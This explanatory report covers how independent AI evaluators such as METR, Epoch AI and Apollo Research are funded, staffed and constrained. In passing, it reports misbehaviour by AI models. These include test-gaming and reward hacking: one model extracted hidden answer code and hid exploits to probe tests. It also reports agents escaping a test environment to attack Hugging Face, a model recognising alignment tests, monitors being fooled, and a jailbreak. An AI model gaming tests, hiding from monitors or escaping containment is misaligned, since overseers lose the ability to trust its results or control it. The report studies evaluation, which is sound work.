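# How independent AI evaluation organisations are funded

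## What independent evaluators do and what the work costs

Independent AI evaluators are outside organisations that test AI developers' advanced models or assess the developers' safety practices. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They all test their own models, but they have a commercial stake in the results, so governments, investors and journalists look for outside assessments. The field is young and small. Three of its best-known organisations, METR, Epoch AI and Apollo Research, took shape in 2022 and 2023, and they rely on an ad hoc mixture of donations, contracts, investment and free computing.

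### Four evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies what AI agents can do unaided and whether their developers could lose control of them. Agents are models that work through a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the group in 2022 out of the evaluation work of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Forecasters and AI companies use the results. METR also advises the European AI Office under a small contract, but donations provide nearly all its income.

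Epoch AI, also a nonprofit, tracks the computing power and data centres used to develop AI, as well as models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a common scoring rule. It built FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, and an index that combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks into one score per model. In early 2025 it left its fiscal sponsor and became a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. Epoch AI (2026) lists citations of its work by the Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency, and quotes a Google DeepMind scientist whose company applies a method from a joint paper with Epoch to its own unreleased models.

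Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. According to its *About Apollo* page, it ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025 and advised governments on loss of control. It is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose in its charter, and it offers a tool that monitors coding agents. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo placed GPT-5.5 in a setting where high scores might block its release, and checked whether it underperformed. The model did not underperform, but in 52 per cent of the samples Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in its written reasoning that it had recognised an alignment test, which makes the good result harder to trust.

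RAND is an outlier among these organisations. It is a large and much older nonprofit that researches nearly every field of public policy and runs research centres for the US federal government. In AI evaluation, it specialises in misuse, meaning the help a model could give someone who wants to do harm. RAND (2024) announced Project Canary, a joint programme with METR to test each new generation of models before release and share the methods with other researchers, policymakers and developers.

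### Five kinds of work

The term "evaluation" covers at least five services, and who has a reason to pay depends on the service.

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, such as how long a task it can complete unaided. Developers have some reason to buy one before a release because they need to know what they are selling. Comparisons across companies are harder to sell because many people are slightly interested in them, but no single buyer is very interested.

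A risk assessment is broader than an evaluation. OpenAI defines an evaluation as one test or measurement, and an assessment as a judgement that may also rest on documents, interviews and a review of procedures. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, shows the difference in practice. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to nonpublic facts about how the companies use them. They combined six benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges, a collection of real incidents and a study of the companies' monitoring systems. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks as an embedded evaluator, an outsider with some of an employee's access for a limited period, and managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. The report concluded that agents inside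 the companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation of their own but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. Regulators and the public most need conclusions like this. Developers need them too, but they have an obvious interest in a favourable result.

Some evaluators investigate incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research examined how the agents had behaved. Evaluators cannot apply for a grant to investigate an incident before it happens, but they need staff who are available at short notice, and someone has to pay those staff between incidents. Governments do this for air accidents, and the other possible funder is the company at fault.

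A third-party audit is an outside check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. Companies in other industries usually pay for their own audits because a law or a customer requires them. The word "audit" implies oversight, so METR has used it carefully. In May 2024 it said publicly that nobody should regard it as having "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. Its early tests were informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements, and they lacked several things an audit would have needed. METR had no standard to audit against and no right to disclose its findings, and neither company had committed to act on them. In OpenAI's case, the testers also never had the final version of the model or the ability to train it further for the test.

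Benchmark building yields a product that others can run themselves, and it has paying customers. OpenAI commissioned the hardest tier of FrontierMath from Epoch AI, and METR paid Epoch for work on a benchmark of long software projects. Developers gain directly from a good benchmark because it shows where their next model needs to improve. This makes benchmark building the easiest of the five kinds of work to sell to the industry, but it is unclear whether the industry would order the tests that the public most needs.

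### What the money buys

Research staff are the main cost. Business Standard puts METR at around 35 employees, with advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Salaries are this high because evaluators compete with AI developers for staff. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, explained in *Quick takes* that judging developers' safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for those developers, at the developers' rates of pay. Epoch AI spent $5 million in 2025 with 21 full-time staff, or about $240,000 per employee including all other expenses, which is less than half of METR's top advertised salary. The only annual figure available here for METR is an operating budget of around $8.2 million reported in 2025. It comes from a nonprofit data aggregator, Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, and is reliable only as an order of magnitude. Models cannot yet take over the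 work of designing evaluations. When METR asked them to invent new ones, its researchers found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Paid human experts are the second part. Calculating a time horizon requires knowing how long each task takes a person, so METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks under much the same conditions as the AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, reports that the experts work in the agents' software environment and earn bonuses for finishing and for beating other experts' times, while METR records their screens and voices to prevent cheating. METR then averages the times from successful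 attempts at each task.

Running models is another cost. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, and agents use tokens in very large numbers. Evaluators need tokens both for tests and for their own daily work. For daily work, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of its models a day in October 2026, at list prices. Over 230 working days that comes to $552,000, more than the top salary in METR's advertisements. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for computing received in July 2026, which would supply one researcher for 250 days at the same rate. Evaluators don't have to use models as heavily as OpenAI does, but the comparison shows why free model use from developers matters so much to METR, which takes no money from them. Free model use is a form of in-kind support, which means support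 other than cash, such as model access, computing or office space.

The cost of security is harder to estimate because most of it is staff time and having fewer options. An evaluator with access to an unreleased model must control who can use it. It must also protect its own tasks, since a model trained on a problem may reproduce the answer without solving it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that for openly available models, METR has to find a hosting company that will keep no record of the data, which rules out some suppliers. Epoch AI published only two of the 50 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

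Publishing an evaluation involves more work than writing up the results. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the claim being tested, the exact system, the budget of tokens and attempts, the methods used to get the model's best performance, and the checks for cheating and other distortions. OpenAI is one of the companies being evaluated, but its list is reasonable, and each item takes staff time.

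### Building, renewing and running a test

Evaluators pay a fixed cost to build a test suite, which involves designing tasks, writing the scoring, building the software that runs the tasks, and measuring how long people take to complete them. They also pay recurring costs to update or replace the suite, because it loses value as models improve. Each additional model they test adds a marginal cost.

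For a hypothetical suite of 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 20 hours, hiring three experts per task at $100 an hour for the human comparison would cost 50 × 20 × 3 × $100 = $300,000. This excludes the cost of designing the tasks and assumes that every expert succeeds.

Not all experts succeed. For its 2025 paper, METR kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460, or 1.6 attempts for every usable one. That ratio is only a rough guide to cost. It could be too high because some of the discarded attempts were at tasks the paper did not include, and because an expert who gives up early costs less than one who works to the end. It could be too low because more people probably fail at 20-hour tasks than at METR's shorter ones. The table shows how the total cost changes if the evaluator pays for every attempt in full, if experts cost more, and if tasks take longer.

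| Assumptions (illustrative) | Paid hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks of 20 hours, three successes each, $100 an hour | 3,000 | $300,000 |
| The same, with 1.6 attempts per success | 4,800 | $480,000 |
| The same, with 1.6 attempts per success and $150 an hour | 4,800 | $720,000 |
| 50 tasks of 160 hours, three successes each, no failures, $100 an hour | 24,000 | $2,400,000 |

An evaluator can save money by hiring fewer experts, and METR already uses estimates where it has no reliable human time. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains of "an exceedingly small, biased sample". ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the figures to include failed attempts and the uncertainty in the human times. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, but counting the failures raised the horizons themselves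 by 28 to 47 per cent. A cheap human comparison may therefore be good enough for estimating a trend, but it is a poor basis for a rule that takes effect when a model passes a fixed threshold. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger experts, which could distort the trend and which the reanalysis could not test.

The last row of the table is there because task suites have to be renewed. A suite can measure a model only if it contains tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and its estimated horizon of 12 hours came with a range of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR had enlarged the suite only the month before. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes that revision, in which staff added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, raising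 the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. They had removed or changed 68 of the original 170 tasks, two in five, within a year of first publishing the method. By May METR was warning readers that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with far longer and more open-ended tasks.

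If horizons double every four months, the recent pace that Newsroom America cites, evaluators will need 160-hour tasks instead of 20-hour ones after a year, and the human comparison will cost eight times as much for the same number of tasks. If horizons double every seven months, METR's figure for the longer record, the cost will still more than triple, to about $1 million. Evaluators will presumably avoid much of this expense by estimating more and measuring less, which will make their results less accurate.

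Testing one more model on a finished suite is far cheaper. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. The process takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs could in theory be done in a day. Staff first adapt the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, and try it on a small practice set. Machines break down and tasks need repair during the process. Several people then review suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gains credit through a shortcut without doing the task. This review can greatly change the result. According to OpenAI's playbook, GPT-5.4 would have had a horizon of roughly 13 hours at first pass, but METR's estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded the runs with reward hacking.

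Model use adds little to this, at least on modest settings. An analysis by Redwood Research puts the cost of a model's work on tasks at its 50 per cent horizon at roughly 3 per cent of the human cost. In the illustrative suite, a task with a human cost of $2,000 would therefore cost $60 per run, and 300 runs would cost $18,000. Costs can rise well above this because models do better with larger budgets. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the token budget tenfold in a cybersecurity test, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and showed no sign of levelling off at the largest budget. A tenfold increase could raise the $18,000 to as much as $180,000. An evaluator short of money can still report a result, but it may only reflect what the model does on a small budget.

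### Why readers do not pay for public results

Economists call something a public good when people can't practicably be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Published evaluation results fit this definition closely. Epoch AI republishes METR's figures on its own site in *METR Time Horizons*. Two reanalyses of METR's public data, by ErnestScribbler and Fithian (2026), checked METR's work for free and helped everyone else interpret its chart. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

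Markets underfund such goods. Suppose the illustrative suite costs $480,000 and its results would benefit a thousand ministries, insurers, investors and newsrooms by $1,000 each. The total benefit would be $1 million, about twice the cost. But each organisation does best by waiting for another to pay and then reading the results for free. An evaluator that relies on sales therefore raises little money, and the work is either not done or done less than the readers would collectively want.

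Evaluators can raise money by selling results privately, and some do. Epoch AI has advised the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. It charges at least industry consulting rates and puts any profit mainly into its public research. But a private answer to an investor's question doesn't inform the public, and an evaluator that put all its findings behind a paywall would lose the regulators, academics and journalists who give those findings influence. Consulting profits can support public work only to the extent that clients want advice.

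The remaining possible funders are the developers. They have the most money, control access to the models, and themselves benefit from a credible test, which can reassure customers and catch a dangerous flaw before release. But they also have the most to lose from an unfavourable finding. If a developer chooses its evaluator and can decline to hire it again, the evaluator has an incentive to be lenient, which personal honesty doesn't entirely remove. METR refuses company money in response to this problem, but this is only a partial solution as long as METR depends on the same companies for tokens and access.

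Some funding arrangements are designed to limit the payer's influence over the result. Donors may give a project grant, which covers one defined piece of work over a fixed period, or general support, which the recipient may spend on anything within its mission. Under a developer-pays arrangement, the company being tested pays the evaluator directly. A levy is a compulsory charge on companies that pays for oversight of their industry. A pooled fund collects money from several payers, and a body that none of them controls alone distributes it. A government can also license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI companies against safety criteria.

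How long funding lasts is a separate choice from who provides it. A project grant can pay for building an evaluation suite, but METR's suite needed two large revisions by the end of its second year. Standing funding commits money for years ahead, with periodic review, to keep a service running. The United States already buys some research on similar terms from federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which private operators run under long-term agreements with government agencies.

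## How far evaluation capacity lags behind frontier development

Independent evaluators have far more money than they had two years ago, but they are still falling behind the companies they test. Staff numbers, the difficulty of the tests and the time available for each model are a better guide to what evaluators cannot do than a comparison of their budgets with the industry's spending, although the budget comparison makes the gap look most dramatic.

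### Money

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned a combined $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, most of it driven by AI, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). METR's commitments equal about one dollar for every $10,000 of that spending.

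The ratio is weak evidence that evaluators need more money, partly because its two figures differ in scope and period. METR is one of several evaluators, and the four companies don't include OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The $725 billion is one year's spending, while METR's commitments may cover several years. If they cover three, they come to $24 million a year, or $1 for roughly every $31,000 the four companies spend.

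Even a well-matched ratio would prove little, because the cost of testing does not scale with the cost of data centres. A $480,000 task suite costs the same to build whether the model was trained on $1 billion of hardware or $10 billion. Evaluators' costs rise with the number of developers, releases and kinds of risk they cover, and with the longer tasks needed to test more capable models, all of which are only loosely related to capital spending.

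Suppose each METR employee costs $600,000 a year, including computing and paid experts. This figure is a guess, set above METR's top advertised salary and well above Epoch AI's spending per employee. A staff of 35 would then cost $21 million a year, and METR's $71 million would last more than three years. A staff of 100 would spend it in 14 months. METR therefore seems to have enough money for its present size, but not for long if it grows to the size it wants.

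### Staff

METR is growing slowly. In April 2026 The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it as a 30-person nonprofit. Business Standard reported a summer figure of around 35, and in October CNBC counted fewer than 50 full-time employees on METR's website. The leading developers employ thousands of people. When OpenAI wanted outside help with its report on the July attack on Hugging Face, METR contributed two employees and a contractor.

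Work inside the companies takes more people. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to judge how much AI is speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Six METR staff, at least one in eight of the organisation, now have access there similar to an employee's. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research is putting a team of six into OpenAI for four months.

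The Anthropic study allows a rough estimate of how many researchers the field needs. Four people spent 11 weeks, or 44 researcher-weeks, on one question at one company. The table shows what it would take to repeat the study at five frontier developers, assuming 46 working weeks a year.

| Coverage of five developers (illustrative) | Researcher-weeks a year | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| One question, once a year | 220 | 5 |
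| One question, every quarter | 880 | 19 |
| Four questions, every quarter | 3,520 | 77 |

Later rounds would probably go faster because the researchers would already know the company. But the table leaves out managers, engineers and everyone who builds the tests. The number of people in the last row is well above METR's whole staff, though still small for an industry of this size.

METR has had trouble finding enough qualified staff. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), relays an interview that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, gave to Business Insider. She said that she would ideally make the team many times larger and that METR can raise the money, but a shortage of talent limits its growth. She also said that governments, companies and even religious groups had asked METR for help, and that there was far more work than its staff could cover.

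Her account differs from an older METR fundraising appeal, which also called the growth of its team the central constraint but added that recruiting was "to some degree, constrained by our fundraising" because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. A salary of $503,000 is high by ordinary standards, but developers can also offer shares, which a nonprofit cannot. Anthropic has since listed on the stock market, in what Newsroom America describes as a blockbuster offering. A researcher who turns down a developer may therefore be giving up much more than the difference in salary. The listing could also help METR in time, since people who have made a fortune from their shares can afford to work for less.

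Some evidence counts against a simple shortage of people. METR's report to its donors for March to June 2026 mentions "strong interest from candidates" and lists the hires that followed: researchers from leading PhD programmes, several infrastructure contractors who became full-time employees, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator that builds benchmarks for particular industries, grew from eight to about 30 employees in 2026. But a report to donors is likely to emphasise good news, and Vals may not need the same kinds of people. METR could easily have plenty of applicants and still be short of senior researchers who can judge a developer's safety arguments.

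### Why tests run out

METR's time-horizon suite reached its limit in 2026, because it contained too few tasks that the best models failed. METR calculates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. If a task takes a skilled person t hours and the model's horizon is h hours, the model's chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. To locate that point, METR needs results on both sides of it, from tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails.

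Long tasks had been scarce from the start. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. When METR introduced the enlarged suite in January, it noted that the latest models could do nearly all of its tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer.

Five tasks are too few for a precise estimate. If a model's true success rate on such long tasks is 50 per cent and each task counts as one independent trial, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5), or about 44 percentage points either way. With 50 tasks it would be about 14 points. METR's repeated runs of each task help less than they seem to, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again for the same reason.

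Cheating by models makes the problem much worse. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same standard agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

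| Treatment of detected cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The interval in the middle row extends to over five years of full-time work, because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the company it was evaluating.

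Other tests have also become too easy for the best models. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) describes how the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath became saturated, meaning that scores were too high to separate the leading models. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, 14 months after launch and only three months after publishing a corrected set of problems.

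METR's enlarged suite was useful for only a few months. From METR's May warning about long horizons until the next large update in November, the best-known public measure of AI progress was unreliable for the most capable models.

The sooner a test suite becomes outdated, the more an evaluator must spend each year to replace it. If a suite costs $480,000 and lasts 14 months, keeping one working test in that area costs about $410,000 a year. If progress doubled in speed and the suite lasted only seven months, the annual cost would be about $820,000. Such a doubling is a real possibility, since METR concluded in November that development at Anthropic, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Much of the evidence for that conclusion is not public.

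The November update raised the ceiling, but it requires more staff time because Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that call for judgment, which a program can't mark. For example, METR employees had to read and score the evaluations that models designed. Matt Putz, one of the contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America.

### Time for each model

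METR can measure public models without permission, but it warns on its time-horizon page that, because of limited capacity, it may publish a measurement well after a model's release or not measure the model at all. A full run takes at least one to two weeks, and new models come out more often than that. By late November 2026, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google had a new model, Gemini Neon. The commentator thezvi wrote in *AI #196* that he had not yet covered their capabilities properly.

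Tests before release are under more pressure because the product can change while evaluators are working. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case from April in which the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute was unable to test the final configuration properly, so the public had only the company's assurance that the safeguards now worked. More staff might not have helped the institute much, because it still needed a proper test of the finished version before launch.

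One way to relieve the pressure is to assess companies periodically instead of at each release. METR argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are a much more promising way to study the risk of a model working against its developer's wishes. Companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so an assessment at launch can come too late. A periodic assessment also lets the evaluator set the timetable and cover several models at once. But judging by the table of researcher-weeks, it takes far more staff time than running a finished suite on one more model.

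### Could developers and AI do more of the testing?

Some of this work may not need outsiders. Developers are putting more effort into safety. OpenAI reports that the working weeks it devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, through new hires and transfers from other research. Developers also have records of real use that no outside benchmark can reproduce. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents could complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of tasks that take four to eight hours.

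In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks such as METR's greatly overstate what models can do in real research. Real work is messier than a self-contained task with a clear right answer. If he is correct, outsiders could learn more by asking companies for their ordinary records than by building another expensive benchmark.

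The companies decide what data to release. Naam, for example, makes little use of data from Anthropic because Anthropic has not published the same detail. A company also chooses which tasks to count and how to judge success, and it could stop publishing if the results became embarrassing. Outsiders still have to check the records, although this should take fewer people than producing them. This is a good reason for the outside workforce to be smaller than the developers' own teams, but it would have to be very skilled.

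In its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving and that the company had shared the incidents. It thought the same monitoring would probably catch worse behaviour. But it warned that if a later model misbehaved less, that model might only have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator could not settle this question with a conventional pre-release test, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

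Automation helps most with running tests. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it. Designing tests is harder to automate, but models are improving. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but they rated those by newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" and those by models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". After another year of progress at that rate, models could be of real help to evaluators in designing tests.

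Automated evaluation is weakest at scoring. A program that accepted every passing answer, including those obtained by cheating, would have given GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of over 270 hours instead of 11. Evaluators can use other models to look for cheating, but then they rely on the kind of system they are supposed to be checking, and someone still has to decide what counts as cheating. For now, automation mainly makes each evaluator more productive, and evaluators will need some of that gain to keep up with longer tasks and more frequent releases.

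### Money, people or access

A limit is binding if relaxing it would let evaluators do more. Which limit is binding matters to funders because a larger grant does little for an organisation that can't hire, and neither money nor staff will help if a developer denies it access.

A shortage of staff appears to limit METR's work on public models. Access can't explain why METR measures some of these models late or not at all, since anyone can use them. Money is an unlikely explanation after August, when METR had commitments worth several years of its likely spending. Barnes's statement also suggests a staff shortage, although a chief executive who is trying to recruit has good reason to stress the need for staff.

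A shortage of money is hard to distinguish from a shortage of people, however. If METR filled its vacancies by doubling salaries, the shortage would have been one of money. But if it filled them by hiring from Apollo, the field would be no larger. Telling these cases apart requires data on how long posts stay open, how many candidates take jobs at AI developers instead, and where new employees come from. Funders could ask evaluators for these figures. If the field is short of experienced people at any realistic salary, training new researchers will do more good than raising pay.

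METR is the best-known evaluator and probably finds it easiest to raise funds, so others may well be short of money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". He was concerned with who pays as well as how much.

Inside the developers, access matters more than money or staff. METR's study at Anthropic had money, time and four researchers on site, but in the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The researchers had seen the evidence but lacked permission to publish it, which hiring a fifth researcher would not have changed. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the public debate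 urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

The main limit on evaluation can also shift from access to staff. In November OpenAI signed agreements for the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. Each such agreement eases the shortage of access but takes experienced staff away from other projects. If METR starts measuring public models later or less often while its staff are inside Anthropic and OpenAI, that will be strong evidence that a shortage of staff now limits evaluation more than a shortage of access.

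Evaluators could make it much easier to tell how far their capacity lags behind frontier development by listing the work they turned down or left unfinished, and whether the reason was a lack of money, staff, access or notice. METR comes close to this in its Anthropic report, which includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A similar table of the assessments METR never started would show funders where more money would help.

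## Grants and donations from philanthropy

Donations fund most of the evaluation work that is free to read. METR and Epoch AI rely mainly on them, and Apollo Research drew on them in its first years. Donors who want public results can pay for them outright, and usually get no product or say over the findings. But they decide whether to give again, so an evaluator with few donors has to plan for the possibility that one will stop.

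### From application to renewal

A grant usually begins with a proposal that sets out the work, the staff and the budget. Some funders invite proposals and others accept them from anyone. The funder's staff question the applicants, look at their earlier work, and decide how much to offer, for how long and with what restrictions.

In AI safety, the decision to make a grant is often formally a recommendation, because the body that studies the proposal does not own the money. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, "recommended" $2,178,700 to Apollo Research for general support, following an earlier round in June 2023. Coefficient Giving's founding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also works through recommendations.

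Many US grantmakers give only or mainly to 501(c)(3) charities. A new group without that status can work under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that accepts donations on its behalf, usually for a fee. Apollo obtained US nonprofit status in late 2024 and planned to leave its sponsor the next quarter, partly to save money.

Evaluators report on their progress after receiving a grant, and they often use the report to ask for more funding. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR described its work on capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring, and said it was seeking funding for all three. METR's staff thanked donors in the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) for making new hires possible. After a progress report, the funder may increase the grant, cut it or let it end. Good work makes renewal more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because a funder's priorities and wealth can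 change.

An evaluator must apply for a grant long before its money runs out. If it has enough to cover r months of spending, wants to keep m months in reserve, and expects a funder to take d months from proposal to payment, it must apply within r − m − d months.

Apollo Research reported in its *18-month update* (2024) that its average runway, the time its money would last at its current rate of spending, was nine months, and that it aimed never to go below six. If a funder took four months to decide and pay, a nine-month runway would shrink to five, one month below Apollo's minimum.

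By the time of the update, Apollo had resolved most of the problems it had listed six months earlier, but it still lacked recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropic funders. Its leaders spent much of their time raising money, which "meaningfully detracted" from technical work and management. It also wanted to hire more people and pay "less uncompetitive" salaries. Apollo was asking for donations in the update, so it had reason to stress its needs. Its spending in each of the first three quarters of 2024 came within 3 per cent of plan, so careless budgeting did not cause its funding problems.

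Apollo had received large grants, including the one for $2.2 million. It wanted assurance that another would follow, because nine months of funding is a weak basis for offering a researcher a permanent job.

### What each kind of gift lets an evaluator plan

General support gives the recipient the most freedom. It can pay for accountants, staff on standby for incidents, and repairs to an old test suite, none of which makes an attractive project. Small donations can also be unrestricted. METR directs most donors to the platform every.org, which passes gifts on in batches with no restriction on their use, according to METR's *Why donate?*. But general support still ends. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* reproduces the funder's description of a two-year grant of $4,132,488 to Epoch, or about $2.1 million a year, which is less than half of what Epoch spent in 2025.

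Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations* records that Open Philanthropy gave Epoch a project grant of $188,558 in 2023 for its "worldview investigations" related to AI. A funder can easily judge a project grant afterwards by checking whether the work exists. But when the project ends, the evaluator needs other money to keep paying the people it hired. If project grants cover only a little of the shared costs, an evaluator can have several large projects and still struggle to pay for its own management.

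With a matching pledge, one donor promises to add to what others give, normally up to a limit. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) describes one that fell well short of its target. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an AI safety nonprofit and not an evaluator. In December 2025 it tried to raise $6 million. Small donors gave $1,802,437 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million, for a total of $3,402,437, or 57 per cent of the goal. The figures fit a dollar-for-dollar match with a ceiling of $1.6 million. If small donors give D, the total under such a match is

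T = D + min(D, $1.6 million)

The matching donor adds a dollar for each dollar that others give, up to the ceiling. If small donors had given only $1 million, MIRI would have received $2 million. A director who had hired staff expecting to reach the $6 million goal would have been $2.6 million short. A match may also add less than it appears to, because the matching donor might have given the money anyway.

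METR has also received money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. Pooling protects a recipient if one contributor loses interest, provided the others stay or the money is already in the fund. It also leaves the evaluator fewer people to persuade, which saves time but means that it loses more money if one of them refuses.

The table compares these forms for an evaluator that expects $3 million and wants to hire permanent staff. It assumes that a project grant allows 15 per cent for general costs.

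| Form of a $3 million gift (illustrative) | Certain at the start | Available for permanent staff |
|---|---|---|
| General support over two years | $3 million | $3 million |
| Project grant | $3 million | $450,000 |
| Match of up to $1.5 million, dollar for dollar | Nothing | Up to $3 million, if others give $1.5 million |
| Grant from a pooled fund | $3 million once agreed | Depends on the fund's terms |

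Even the funding in the first row supports permanent jobs for only two years. Salaries in this field have also risen quickly, so a fixed sum can pay for noticeably less research in the second year than in the first.

### Epoch AI's donors

Epoch AI publishes a list of its donors with dates, purposes and nearly all the amounts, which makes it the best public example of how philanthropy funds an evaluator. The table adds up the gifts from June 2022 to October 2026.

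| Donor | Listed donations | Share of stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | Not stated | – |
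| **Total stated** | **$50,056,707** | **100%** |

Coefficient Giving has provided about 96 per cent of the donated money that Epoch lists. Its share of Epoch's whole income is lower, because the list omits gifts under $70,000 and paid work for OpenAI and others, which Epoch lists separately without amounts. Coefficient has probably still provided most of Epoch's income, since its share would fall below half only if Epoch had received more than $45.6 million from unlisted sources, about nine times what it spent in all of 2025.

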